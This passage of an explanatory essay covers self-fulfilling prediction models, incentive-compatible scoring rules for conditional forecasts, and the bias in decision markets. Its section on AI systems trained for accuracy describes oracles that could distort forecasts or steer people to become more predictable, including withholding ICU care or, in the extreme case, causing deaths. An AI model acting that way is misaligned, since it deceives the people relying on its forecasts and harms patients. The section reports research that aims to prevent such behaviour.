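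Suppose the true chances of surviving six months are these, and half the patients have each kind of tumour:

| | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 50% | 30% |

Everyone in the records had radiotherapy, so the model predicts 70% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% for those with fast-growing ones. The centre therefore treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients who still get radiotherapy don't benefit from it, and survival among those who no longer get it falls from 50% to 30%.

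A common measure of such a model's discrimination is the AUC, which is how often the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC was about 60% before the change and is 70% after it, because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than before.

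A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 50% survival for patients who now survive 30% of the time, but not whether the change was good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated after doctors start using it only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes treatment only where treatment has no effect. A model that improves care must therefore lose its calibration, just as a harmful one does.

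The usual response to lost calibration is to retrain the model. Here, the new model would predict 70% and 30%, the centre would keep treating the wrong patients, and the predictions would come true every year. The retrained model is a fixed point and performatively stable, yet 20 in every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours lose their chance of living another six months because the centre uses it.

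A good model can look inaccurate because people act on its predictions. Fybish and Susnjak discuss hospitals that predict which patients will soon have to return, and arrange extra follow-up care for those at high risk. If the care works, fewer of these patients come back, and the predictions look worse. A hospital could then withdraw a model that was helping patients because it seemed inaccurate.

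The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models even when the treatment worked about equally well for both groups. Their proofs cover only a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, so they don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

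With the four numbers in the table, the centre would have seen that it should treat the fast-growing tumours. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment. But the centre's old records couldn't have supplied all four numbers, because they contained no untreated patients. Comparing survival before and after the change would give some indication, but other things may have changed at the same time. The researchers argue that the best test is to give the model to a randomly chosen group of doctors or other care-givers, withhold it from the rest, and compare how the two groups' patients do.

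## Paying forecasters for honest conditional forecasts

A forecaster who could supply the medical centre's missing survival rates might have a reason to misreport them. The centre can reward her accuracy only for the treatment it gives, so she may earn more by getting it to choose a different treatment.

### The Brier score

A *scoring rule* is a formula for a forecaster's pay that depends on her forecast and on what happens. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950, for weather forecasts. If f is the forecast probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is:

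S(f, y) = −(f − y)²

The score runs from −1, for someone who was certain and wrong, to 0, for someone who was certain and right. An employer can add a fixed fee so that the forecaster never ends up owing money. If she believes that the event has probability p, she expects a score of:

−p(1 − f)² − (1 − p)f² = −(f − p)² − p(1 − p)

Her forecast f appears only in the first term on the right, which reaches its maximum of zero when f = p. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a score of −0.21 if she says 70% and −0.25 if she says 90%. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. The Brier score is strictly proper. A flat fee of $5 is proper but not strictly proper, because it pays a careless forecaster as much as an honest one.

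The other term, p(1 − p), measures how hard the event is to predict. It is 0.25 for an event with an even chance and 0 for a certain one. A forecaster who can't influence p can ignore this term. Boeken and colleagues note that McCarthy, in a 1956 paper on scoring rules, explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her could influence the event. That assumption fails when someone uses the forecast to make a decision.

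### A lie that pays

In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave an example of what can then go wrong. Suppose a company can launch one of two products, and always launches the one with the higher forecast. The forecaster knows that one would succeed with 50% probability and the other with 25%. With the Brier score, as Boeken and colleagues calculate, she does better to lie:

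| | Forecast for the better product | Forecast for the worse product | Product launched | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 25% | Better | −0.25 |
| Dishonest | 20% | 25% | Worse | −0.19 |

The lie halves the company's chance of success. The forecaster benefits because a product that probably fails is easier to predict than one that succeeds half the time. Like the government that never tried masks, the company would never find out, because about a quarter of the products it launched would succeed, as she had forecast.

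A forecaster at the medical centre would have the same motive to lie. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 30% without it, so an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.25 if they get radiotherapy and −0.21 if they don't. She could earn the extra 0.04 by claiming that radiotherapy lowers their chances. If radiotherapy raised survival to 80%, she would expect −0.16 when they got it and would have no reason to lie. Paying for accuracy leads to the right decision only when the better option is at least as easy to predict as the alternative.

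Some employers pay a forecaster for how much she improves on an earlier forecast, which gives her a different motive, to steer them towards the option they were most mistaken about. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to be profitable. The current forecast is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

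### Two impossibility results

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem extends beyond the Brier score to other symmetric scoring rules, which would work the same way if we swapped the labels "success" and "failure". If the decider always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric rule can both reward accuracy and guarantee that the forecaster will lead the decider to the best option.

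With two outcomes, an honest forecaster's expected score under any strictly proper rule is a convex function of p, so its graph curves upwards like a U. If the rule is symmetric, the score is the same at 25% as at 75%, so the bottom is at 50%. She therefore always prefers the company to launch the product with a 25% chance.

In this example, at least the forecast for the product that the company launched was honest. Boeken and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that even the forecast for the chosen option can be dishonest. They assume that the forecast affects the outcome only through the option taken, which guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists. Even then, no ordinary scoring rule is proper for every way a decider might respond to forecasts. The theorem covers any rule that can give a slightly wrong forecast for an easily predicted option a better score than a perfect forecast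 for a less predictable one.

Suppose doctors may use a new treatment only if its forecast risk of complications is 20% or less. The true risk is 25%, and the old treatment has a risk of 50%. An honest forecaster expects −0.25, because the doctors have to use the old treatment. If she lowers her forecast for the new treatment to 20%, they use it, and she expects −(0.05)² − 0.1875 = −0.19. The patients are better off, but the doctors have the wrong risk figure for the treatment they are giving.

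The theorem does not exclude rules that suit a particular kind of decider, or that use more information than one forecast and one outcome. All the known remedies do one or the other.

### Choosing at random and dividing the score

The company could sometimes launch the product with the lower forecast, to give every forecast some chance of being tested. This isn't enough by itself to make honesty the forecaster's better option. If the company did so 10% of the time, the forecaster would expect about −0.24 from honesty and −0.20 from the lie.

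Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, add a correction, which is to divide the score by the probability with which the decider took that option. Let d be the probability of taking option A and s its ordinary score. The forecaster gets s/d with probability d, so option A contributes this much to her expected pay:

d · (s / d) = s

The probability cancels, so her expected pay is the sum of the expected scores for all the options, as if the company could test every forecast. She can still influence what the company does, but doing so doesn't raise her expected pay.

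| | Better product's contribution | Worse product's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (50%, 25%) | −0.25 | −0.1875 | −0.4375 |
| Dishonest (20%, 25%) | −0.34 | −0.1875 | −0.5275 |

She understated the better product's chances by 30 percentage points, so the lie that used to earn her an extra 0.06 now loses her 0.09, the square of 0.30.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the decider must give every option some chance of being taken to create a strict incentive for honesty about all of them. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that the decider will certainly not take, any given report would earn both of them the same on average, because their disagreement can't affect their pay. Their honest reports differ, so at least one of them would do as well or better by copying the other's.

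This remedy lowers the company's chance of success from 50% to 47.5%, because the company launches the worse product 10% of the time. It could reduce that loss by launching the worse product only 1% of the time, but it would then have to multiply the score by 100 whenever it did so. As the probability of the least likely option approaches zero, the decider's maximum possible payment grows without limit. Chen and colleagues conclude that a decider should give the best option as much probability as her budget allows. Their proof assumes that forecasters care only about their average pay, which is doubtful when they face a small chance of a loss 100 times the usual size.

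Hudson (2025) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit to taking a terrible option if a random draw selects it, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. A hospital could reasonably randomise between two treatments that both seem promising, but no ethics committee would let it give 1% of its patients a treatment it expected to kill them. If forecasters know that the hospital would ignore such a draw, they can again make any forecast they like about that treatment.

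### Paying in proportion to results

A company that doesn't want to randomise can give the forecaster a stake in the result, such as a fixed share of the profits. She then wants the company to make the best choice, so she has no reason to mislead it about which choice that is. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out what else a decision maker can learn this way from an expert who recommends an option and forecasts its outcome.

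They show that the decider can also learn the expected utility of the recommended option by selling the expert shares at rising prices. Suppose the company offers 100 shares, each of which pays $1 if the product it launches succeeds. The price rises steadily from almost nothing for the first share to $1 for the last. The expert recommends a product and buys shares until the next one would cost more than she thinks it is worth.

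| Product she recommends | Shares she buys | Cost | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better (50%) | 50 | $12.50 | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| Worse (25%) | 25 | $3.13 | $6.25 | $3.13 |

She makes most by recommending the better product, and the company can tell from her 50 shares that she gives it a 50% chance.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the decider can't give the expert a strict reason to be honest about anything else about the options' outcomes. In the example, this barely restricts the forecast for the better product, because a product can only succeed or fail and the expected utility fixes the probability of success. But suppose one product would certainly make $1 million, and another has an even chance of making $2 million or nothing. Their expected profit is the same, and no payment rule that guarantees good recommendations can also reward the expert for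 saying which kind of product the company is about to launch. Under a rule that did reward this, she would sometimes recommend a slightly worse product because its results were easier to forecast. The company also learns nothing reliable about the product it doesn't launch, except that the expert thinks it is no better.

The expert must never be able to bet against the project, because someone who profits when a project fails has a reason to recommend the one most likely to fail. With several experts, the decision maker also has to reward some whose information turns out to be useless, since she can't, in general, pay each one according to how much they changed her mind.

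Chen and colleagues conclude that a decider can get an honest recommendation from a single expert if and only if the decider's preferences among probability distributions can be represented by a convex function. The expert's expected pay for any given report is an average of the possible payments, weighted by the true probabilities, so the most she can expect to earn by choosing among reports is a convex function of those probabilities. Someone who maximises expected utility meets this condition, but someone who prefers an even chance of two outcomes to a certainty of either does not.

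Hudson objects that this approach only works if the decider can measure her own utility. A company can use its profits, but a government that wants to improve people's lives has no comparable measure. If it judges afterwards how well things have gone and pays the expert accordingly, the expert has a reason to influence that judgement, even by bribery or threats.

A share in the results may also be too small to outweigh an expert's private interest in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and otherwise in a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes a *compensation rule*, which sets the forecaster's payment so that theaggregate of the payment and her gain from the mayor's decision equals a proper score. To set the payment,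 the mayor needs to know how much the forecaster cares about the hall. If the mayor knows this only roughly, Boutilier can still bound how far the forecaster would misreport. Unlike the company launching a product, the mayor can check the forecast whatever she decides, because the ceremony doesn't affect the weather.

### A bonus for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues get round the limit on what a decider can learn by assuming that she knows something about the options. Suppose she doesn't know which is best, but knows that their expected utilities differ by more than some amount Δ. She can then pay the forecaster the utility of the result plus a small bonus for accuracy:

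pay = utility of the result + Δ × accuracy score

Both the utility and the accuracy score must lie between 0 and 1. The bonus can never exceed Δ, so it can't make up for what the forecaster loses by steering the decider to a worse option. Once she accepts that the decider will take the best option, she can increase her bonus only by forecasting that option's outcome correctly.

In the example, the products' chances of success differ by 25 percentage points. If success has a utility of 1, Δ is 0.2, and the accuracy score is 1 plus the Brier score, honesty has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. The lie yields 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 ≈ 0.41. Overstating the better product's chances as 60% yields 0.648, slightly less than honesty.

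The incentive can be weak. If the company knew only that the products differed by at least one percentage point, the bonus for accuracy could be no more than 0.01, and a forecaster who exaggerated by ten points would lose 0.0001. The method suits choices such as whether to perform a risky operation, which will probably turn out either much better or much worse than the alternative. The decider still has to measure her utility, and she gets no reliable forecast for the options she rejects.

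### Scoring an estimate of the error

The lie in Othman and Sandholm's example paid because the Brier score combines the forecaster's error, (f − p)², with the unpredictability of the outcome, p(1 − p). Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the error. The decider doesn't know p, but she can estimate the error if she uses the same forecast in several independent cases. Suppose she takes an option n times and it succeeds in a share p̂ of them. Their estimate of the squared error is:

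(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1)

The second term corrects for luck, since even a perfect forecast will usually differ from the share of successes in a small sample. If a chain of shops launches a product in 20 towns and it succeeds in 12, a forecast of 50% has an estimated squared error of 0.01 − 0.24/19, or about −0.003. A true squared error can't be negative, but the estimate is right on average, and the forecaster's incentives require only that. A forecast of 80% would have an estimated squared error of about 0.027. If the chain has taken several options, it averages their estimates, weighting each by how often it chose that option.

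Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster paid in this way does best, on average, by being right about the options the decider takes. This holds however the decider responds to forecasts, provided that a correct forecast exists, and she doesn't need to know the probability with which she takes each option. This solves the problem of the doctors with the 20% limit, because shading the forecast from 25% to 20% now has an expected cost of 0.0025 and brings no gain.

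The method doesn't fully solve the company's problem. A forecaster who lies about the better product gives a perfect forecast for the worse one, so her expected error is zero, the same as if she had been honest about both. She no longer profits from the lie, but she doesn't lose by it. To give her a reason to be honest, the company would again have to launch both products some of the time. It must also launch each one at least twice before it can calculate the estimate, so the method can't be used for one-time decisions.

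### Competing forecasters

Hudson's remedy needs neither random choices nor a measure of the decider's utility, but it does need at least two forecasters. Each receives her own score for the option taken, minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters:

first forecaster's pay = S(f₁, y) − S(f₂, y)

The first forecaster is paid her score minus the second's, and the second is paid the same amount with the opposite sign, so the total is always zero. Steering the company towards a more predictable product would raise both scores equally and leave the difference unchanged, so a forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than her rival.

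The company also needs a way to combine their forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, it judges each option by the most favourable forecast that anyone has given for it, and takes the option that then looks best. Here is what the two forecasters can expect in the example, with each one's forecast for the better product first:

| First forecaster | Second forecaster | Product launched | First one's pay | Second one's pay |
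|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Better | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | Worse | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Better | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | Worse | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | Worse | −0.12 | 0.12 |

If both forecasters understate the better product, either can gain by telling the truth. The company goes by the more favourable forecast, so it will believe her and launch the better product, and her forecast will prove more accurate than her rival's. If both overstate the worse product, either can again gain by telling the truth. The company will then believe her rival and launch the worse product, and the result will show that the rival's forecast was too high.

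The general proof has the same two steps. In an *equilibrium*, no forecaster could do better by changing her own report while the others kept theirs. Hudson first shows that everyone expects exactly zero in any equilibrium. The second step is that if anyone has understated the best option, or overstated an option so that it looks better than the best one really is, then someone could expect more than zero by being honest, so the reports aren't in equilibrium. In every equilibrium, therefore, the forecasts for the best option are honest and the decider takes it.

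A decider might find it hard to ignore the less favourable forecast. Hudson proves that with two forecasters, the decider can use the average of their forecasts instead, as long as she maximises expected utility or has similarly consistent preferences. By randomising among the options she finds acceptable, she can also get honest forecasts for some that she doesn't usually take. Unlike in the scheme of Chen and colleagues, she never has to risk an option she considers terrible. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum payment gives forecasters the required incentive, so they are unlikely to have that incentive unless somebody deliberately sets it up.

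The options have to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence what she orders there. For instance, a prediction that she won't enjoy her meal might lead her to choose something cheap. Listing every possible meal separately could produce a very long list, but the diner can split the list in half, ask for forecasts about each half, keep the better half and repeat. She would need about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

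### When forecasters know different things

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's longer account of the work, explains what happens without this assumption. Suppose the second forecaster knows nothing and says 50% for everything. The second forecaster's score is then always −0.25, so the first forecaster's pay is her own Brier score plus a constant, and she again has a motive to steer the company. If the company averages the two forecasts, she can again say 20% for the better product and 25% for the worse one. The averages are then 35% and 37.5%, so the company launches the worse product and she expects 0.06 instead of 0.

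This is a serious limitation, because people usually consult several experts in the hope that they know different things. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that works for experts with private information and came to doubt that one exists. Part of the difficulty is that the decider's choice reveals something about the other experts' reports. Each expert therefore has a reason to forecast what will happen *given that the decider chooses* an option, which can differ from what she believes about the option now. Hudson conjectures that experts who repeatedly revised their forecasts in public would come to share their information, but an expert might mislead the others in early rounds to profit from their mistakes later.

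Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a simpler arrangement for cases where one of two experts knows which option is best. The decider can follow that expert's recommendation and pay him in proportion to the resulting utility. She can then pay the second expert for an accurate forecast of what that option will bring. The second expert can't change the decision, so an ordinary Brier score is enough to keep the forecast honest. This gives the decider a full forecast for the option she takes, even if the experts know different things. However, she must be able to measure her utility and know beforehand which expert should make the recommendation.

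### AI systems trained for accuracy

Hudson's main concern is with AI. Some researchers have proposed making powerful AI safer by building systems, often called oracles, that only answer questions and don't pursue goals in the world. But an oracle that tried to make its forecasts as accurate as possible might choose forecasts that made people easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues discussed this danger in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), and Hudson cites them for the worst case, in which a system could increase its accuracy by causing people's deaths, since dead people are easier to predict.

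Hudson gives a less extreme example, in which an intensive care unit gives extra care to any patient whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If a forecasting system makes a single forecast, it gets its best expected Brier score, −0.13, by saying exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care. If it says slightly more than 70%, the patient gets the care, but the expected score is about −0.41. Asking for a separate forecast for each option doesn't help. Honest forecasts lead the unit to provide the extra care and have an expected score of −0.16. If the system falsely puts the risk with extra care above 90%, the unit withholds the care and the expected score is −0.09.

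Developers usually train predictive models on records that the model's forecasts can't affect, so it isn't obvious how a model would learn to do this. Hudson suggests several ways. A model might come to search for the forecasts with the highest expected score. Developers or customers might keep the models that had proved most accurate in use, including some that were accurate because their forecasts influenced what happened. Or a model that had learned to score well on historical data might keep trying to score well when its forecasts could affect the outcome.

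An AI system's predictions could become more accurate because they influence people, and a developer would mistake that accuracy for skill. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants repeatedly faced a version of Newcomb's problem in which an AI system predicted their choices. The system followed a fixed policy and learned nothing about the participants, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Participants increasingly took both boxes when the system always predicted two-boxing, while accuracy changed little when it always predicted one-boxing. The system had no aim, so this isn't evidence that AI systems try to steer people. But a developer who kept the models with the best records would have favoured the one that always predicted two-boxing.

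Hudson tested zero-sum training on small models in an artificial setting with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A randomly generated neural network fixed the true probabilities, and a simulated decider usually took the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson deliberately designed the training to reward the models for influencing the decider. With ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decider took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decider's utility stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all the actions and the decider's utility both kept improving.

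In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the decider. The most effective treatment was to make two forecasts from the same model compete, switching off random parts of the model so that the forecasts differed slightly. This reduced the steering faster and further than just removing the reward for it.

These results support the theory, but only in a very simple setting where the models had been pushed into steering. According to Hudson's project report *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, on the funding site Manifund, the results also held when the competing forecasters had different information, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. In *Safe Predictive Agents*, Hudson considers the theory more important than the experiments, because it is meant for systems that pursue accuracy more deliberately than these models could.

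Using two copies of one model also seems to remove the problem of private information, since the copies know the same things. But whether they report honestly depends on how each copy reasons about the other, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. A copy that follows causal decision theory treats its twin's forecast as fixed, so it tries to be more accurate than its twin and reports honestly. A copy that follows evidential decision theory expects its twin to report whatever it reports, so it expects a score of zero from any forecast and has no reason to prefer an honest one. Hudson considers it an open problem how to ensure that a model reasons causally.

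Others want to avoid giving the system any stake in its accuracy after release. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI, built around a predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world. The predictor's training would be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it would depend only on a fixed set of data and the assumptions built in at the start. Developers could not train the predictor on the results of its own released forecasts, or use those results to choose between versions. This would rule out the kind of selection that could have favoured the two-boxing predictor.

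The data would also distinguish facts from things people have said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The training data would record that the company made the statement, and the predictor would have to infer from all the evidence whether the product was safe. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating what people say, including when they are trying to persuade someone. A separate program would use the predictor to estimate how likely each answer was to cause harm, and would withhold the answer if the risk was too high.

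Hudson doubted that anyone could build such a system on purpose, because a process that selects for accurate forecasts might equally select an agent that wants to appear accurate. Bengio and colleagues respond that to cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few of the predictors that training could produce would do this, and that consequence-invariant training does not favor those few. From assumptions of this kind, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

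The disagreement is therefore about whether dangerous predictors are that rare, and whether training on a fixed set of data might favour them by accident. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think it wouldn't, but they haven't yet built the full system. They say what the step that separates facts from statements must achieve, but don't provide a finished method for it. Their proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as a wrong forecast for an option nobody had tried.

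## Decision markets and the bias from later information

A company can get a conditional forecast without hiring forecasters by letting anyone bet on what will follow from each option and reading the forecast off the prices. The economist Robin Hanson first proposed this on 25 April 1996 and calls such markets decision markets. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) describes the proposal as combining two older ideas: speculative markets are good at gathering scattered information, and information is mainly valuable when it informs a particular decision.

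### How the markets work

Hanson often uses the example of a board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. The board opens two markets in contracts that will pay whatever a share in the company is worth in two years. Traders in the first market get their money back unless the board dismisses the chief executive this month, and traders in the second get theirs back unless it keeps her. If the contracts trade at $105 in the first market and $100 in the second, traders appear to expect a share to be worth $5 more if she goes.

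These are the called-off bets that Jeffrey used to measure conditional probability. A market can produce the same price without refunds. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* give the example of a war that might follow a troop movement. Traders exchange two kinds of ticket. The first pays $1 if the troops move and war follows, and the second pays $1 if the troops move, whether or not war follows. If the first is worth 12 cents and the second 40 cents, the probability of war given that the troops move is 12/40, or 30%.

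Hanson calls government by decision market *futarchy*. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* explains, citizens would vote on how to measure their welfare, bettors would price each policy's effect on that measure, and the government would adopt the policy with the best price. No country does this, but Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported in October 2026 that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, organisations that run on blockchain software.

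Decision markets face practical objections. Someone who can earn 4% a year in a savings account has little reason to correct a price if the bet would tie up her money for years and might well end in a refund. A rich trader might also manipulate prices to get the policy he wants. The objection that matters here applies even if trading is active, no one manipulates prices, and prices match the conditional probabilities exactly.

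### When the choice reveals something

A dismissal and a low share price can occur together even when the dismissal didn't lower the price. A recession, for example, might lower the share price and lead the board to dismiss the chief executive. The board can rule this out by measuring the share price after the decision, since a fall in the price next year can't cause a dismissal this month. But this timing doesn't remove confounders. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight describes a company with a new billionaire owner. The chief executive is bad at her job, but there are rumours that the owner hates her and wants to sack her and then ruin the company out of spite.

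Suppose a replacement would add $5 to a share's value, and a spiteful owner would reduce it by $40 no matter who was in charge. Traders think there is a 20% chance the rumours are true. A spiteful owner would dismiss her 90% of the time, and an ordinary owner 20% of the time.

| | Share value if dismissed | Share value if kept |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is spiteful | $65 | $60 |
| Owner is not spiteful | $105 | $100 |
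| Market price | $84 | $99 |

If the owner dismisses her, the chance that he is spiteful rises to 53%, and if he keeps her, it falls to 3%. The prices therefore make it look as though dismissing her would cost shareholders $15 a share, when it would earn them $5. The table has the same form as the hospital's records, with the owner's character in place of the severity of the illness.

Dynomight also cites a play-money market from 2022. It put the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and implied a chance of 5.4% if NATO didn't. The obvious explanation for the gap is that enforcing the zone would have led to clashes with Russian aircraft. Declaring one would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other risks. We can't tell from the two prices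 how much of the gap came from each.

The decider doesn't need bad motives for the prices to mislead. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, imagines a board that knows more than the traders and always does what is best for the shares. Here is a simplified version of his example, with two equally likely situations:

| | Share value if dismissed | Share value if kept |
|---|---|---|
| Her strategy is failing | $100 | $60 |
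| Her strategy is working | $100 | $130 |
| Average | $100 | $95 |
| Market price | $100 | $130 |

The traders don't know which situation the company is in, and on their information dismissing her is better by $5. But they do know that the board will keep her only if her strategy is working. A contract that stands only if the board keeps her is therefore worth $130, and the prices make keeping her look $30 better. This doesn't harm a board that already knows whether the strategy is working, but it would mislead a shareholder who used the prices to decide how to vote.

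This is *decision selection bias*, the gap between an option's conditional price and its causal effect when the choice depends on information the price doesn't reflect. Hanson chose his example as a worst case, and after drawing many others he concluded that the bias seldom reverses the advice. But his drawings all assume a decider who picks the better option for the company, so we can't learn from them how often the advice would be reversed with a spiteful owner or an aggressive alliance.

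### An early general statement

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes the problem in terms of causal inference. Its example is a market on whether North Korea will attack the United States with a nuclear weapon, conditional on whether Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush wins the 2016 election. Everyone in the market knows that there are seven equally likely cases. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of them, and a rebel overthrows him in the other three.

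| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power | 2 cases, 1 with an attack | 2 cases, 1 with an attack |
| The rebel takes over | 1 case, no attack | 2 cases, no attack |

By stipulation, the election has no effect on whether there is an attack. If the voters intervened to elect either candidate in all seven cases, there would still be an attack in two of them, so the causal probability is 2/7 for both. But there is an attack in 1/3 of the cases in which Clinton wins and 1/4 of those in which Bush wins. Market prices would reflect these last two probabilities, so a country that used the prices to choose its president would pick Bush for no good reason.

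The adjustment formula would remove the bias. Separate markets for each combination of candidate and North Korean leader would give a 1/2 chance of attack with Kim in power and no chance without him, whoever won. Weighting these by the probabilities that Kim is or isn't in power, 4/7 and 3/7, gives 2/7 again. But each further confounder multiplies the number of markets. Ten yes-or-no confounders would require 1,024 markets for each candidate, nearly all of which would end in refunds. People would also have to agree on the confounders in advance.

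A reader objected that if everyone knew before the election whether Kim had fallen, the prices would be the same for both candidates. Anders_H agreed that the order of events matters. The bias arises when people trade first, then something happens that affects both the decision and the outcome, and then someone decides.

Dynomight credits this 2015 post as the earliest they know of to state the problem in full generality. Hanson has a claim to priority, since he warned in slides from 2002 that prices can contradict what traders believe if the traders expect the decider to use information they lack. He also called the problem "related to" Newcomb's. The 2015 post added the distinction between P(O | A) and P(O | do(A)), and an example in which nobody in the market knows more than anyone else.

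### The scanned coin

A coin example shows more simply how later information gets into an earlier price. In *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, a post from June 2025, Dynomight offers you a contract that pays $1 if a bent coin lands heads. If you think the chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, your overall chance is 40%, so you would pay up to 40 cents.

Now suppose that after you buy the contract, the seller scans the coin with a laser and works out its true chance of heads. If this is more than 50%, the seller flips the coin and the bet stands. Otherwise you get your money back. If you pay x, your expected profit is:

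0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.60 − x)

The first term is for the 20% coin, which brings a refund, and the second is for the 60% coin. You break even when x is 60 cents, so it is worth paying up to that much for a bet on a coin that you think has a 40% chance of landing heads.

Dynomight calculates that the contract is worth 55 cents in this case, using a formula that treats a cancelled bet as worth 50 cents. As a commenter pointed out, a cancelled bet actually refunds what you paid, so at 55 cents you would still expect a profit of 2.5 cents. Correcting this makes the bias larger, which strengthens Dynomight's argument.

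The price of 60 cents is correct as a conditional probability, since the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the bet stands. But it would be a mistake to use that price to decide whether to flip this coin *now*. If a second coin were certain to have a 55% chance of heads, its contract would cost 55 cents. Someone who wanted heads, had no scanner and went by the prices would choose the first coin, even though its chance of heads is only 40%.

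Any reliable filter between the bet and the decision has the same effect. The blogger Scott Alexander once suggested using a market to predict whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read the commenter's appeal. Dynomight asks what would happen if Alexander had an assistant who passed on only the appeals with at least an 80% chance of success. A bet on a hopeless appeal would then stand only if the assistant had passed it on, so even that appeal would trade at 80% or more. One reader replied that a person who bought every contract below 80% could still lose money, because better-informed traders would sell her only contracts on appeals that Alexander was going to reject. That seems right, so the size of the distortion depends on both the filter and the other traders.

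### Two coins on Manifold

Dynomight's post also describes a market with two coins. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or never does, and there is a 59% chance that it always does. When trading ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Dynomight predicted that people would pay more for B, even though A is more likely to land heads.

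Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, ran the experiment in 2025 and added a rule that he would reveal B's true nature a day before trading closed. Traders soon pushed B up to about 90%. Another user opened further markets based on the two prices to try to correct the gap between them, but the gap remained.

The price makes sense as the chance of heads *given that the organiser flips B*. After the reveal, B should end up with the higher price if it always lands heads, and A should if B never does. Suppose that the wrong coin has the higher price at the close with probability α in either case. Then the organiser flips B with probability 0.59(1 − α) when it always lands heads, and with probability 0.41α when it never does. So the price of B before the reveal should be:

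P(heads | B flipped) = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

| How often the wrong coin ends up higher | Price of B before the reveal |
|---|---|
| Never | $1.00 |
| 5% | 96 cents |
| 10% | 93 cents |
| 14% | 90 cents |
| 25% | 81 cents |
| 50% | 59 cents |

We would therefore expect a price of 90% if traders thought there was about a 14% chance of a mistake at the close. We can't take the 14% too literally, since people trade less carefully with play money. But the price would fall to 59% only if the final choice were unrelated to B's true nature.

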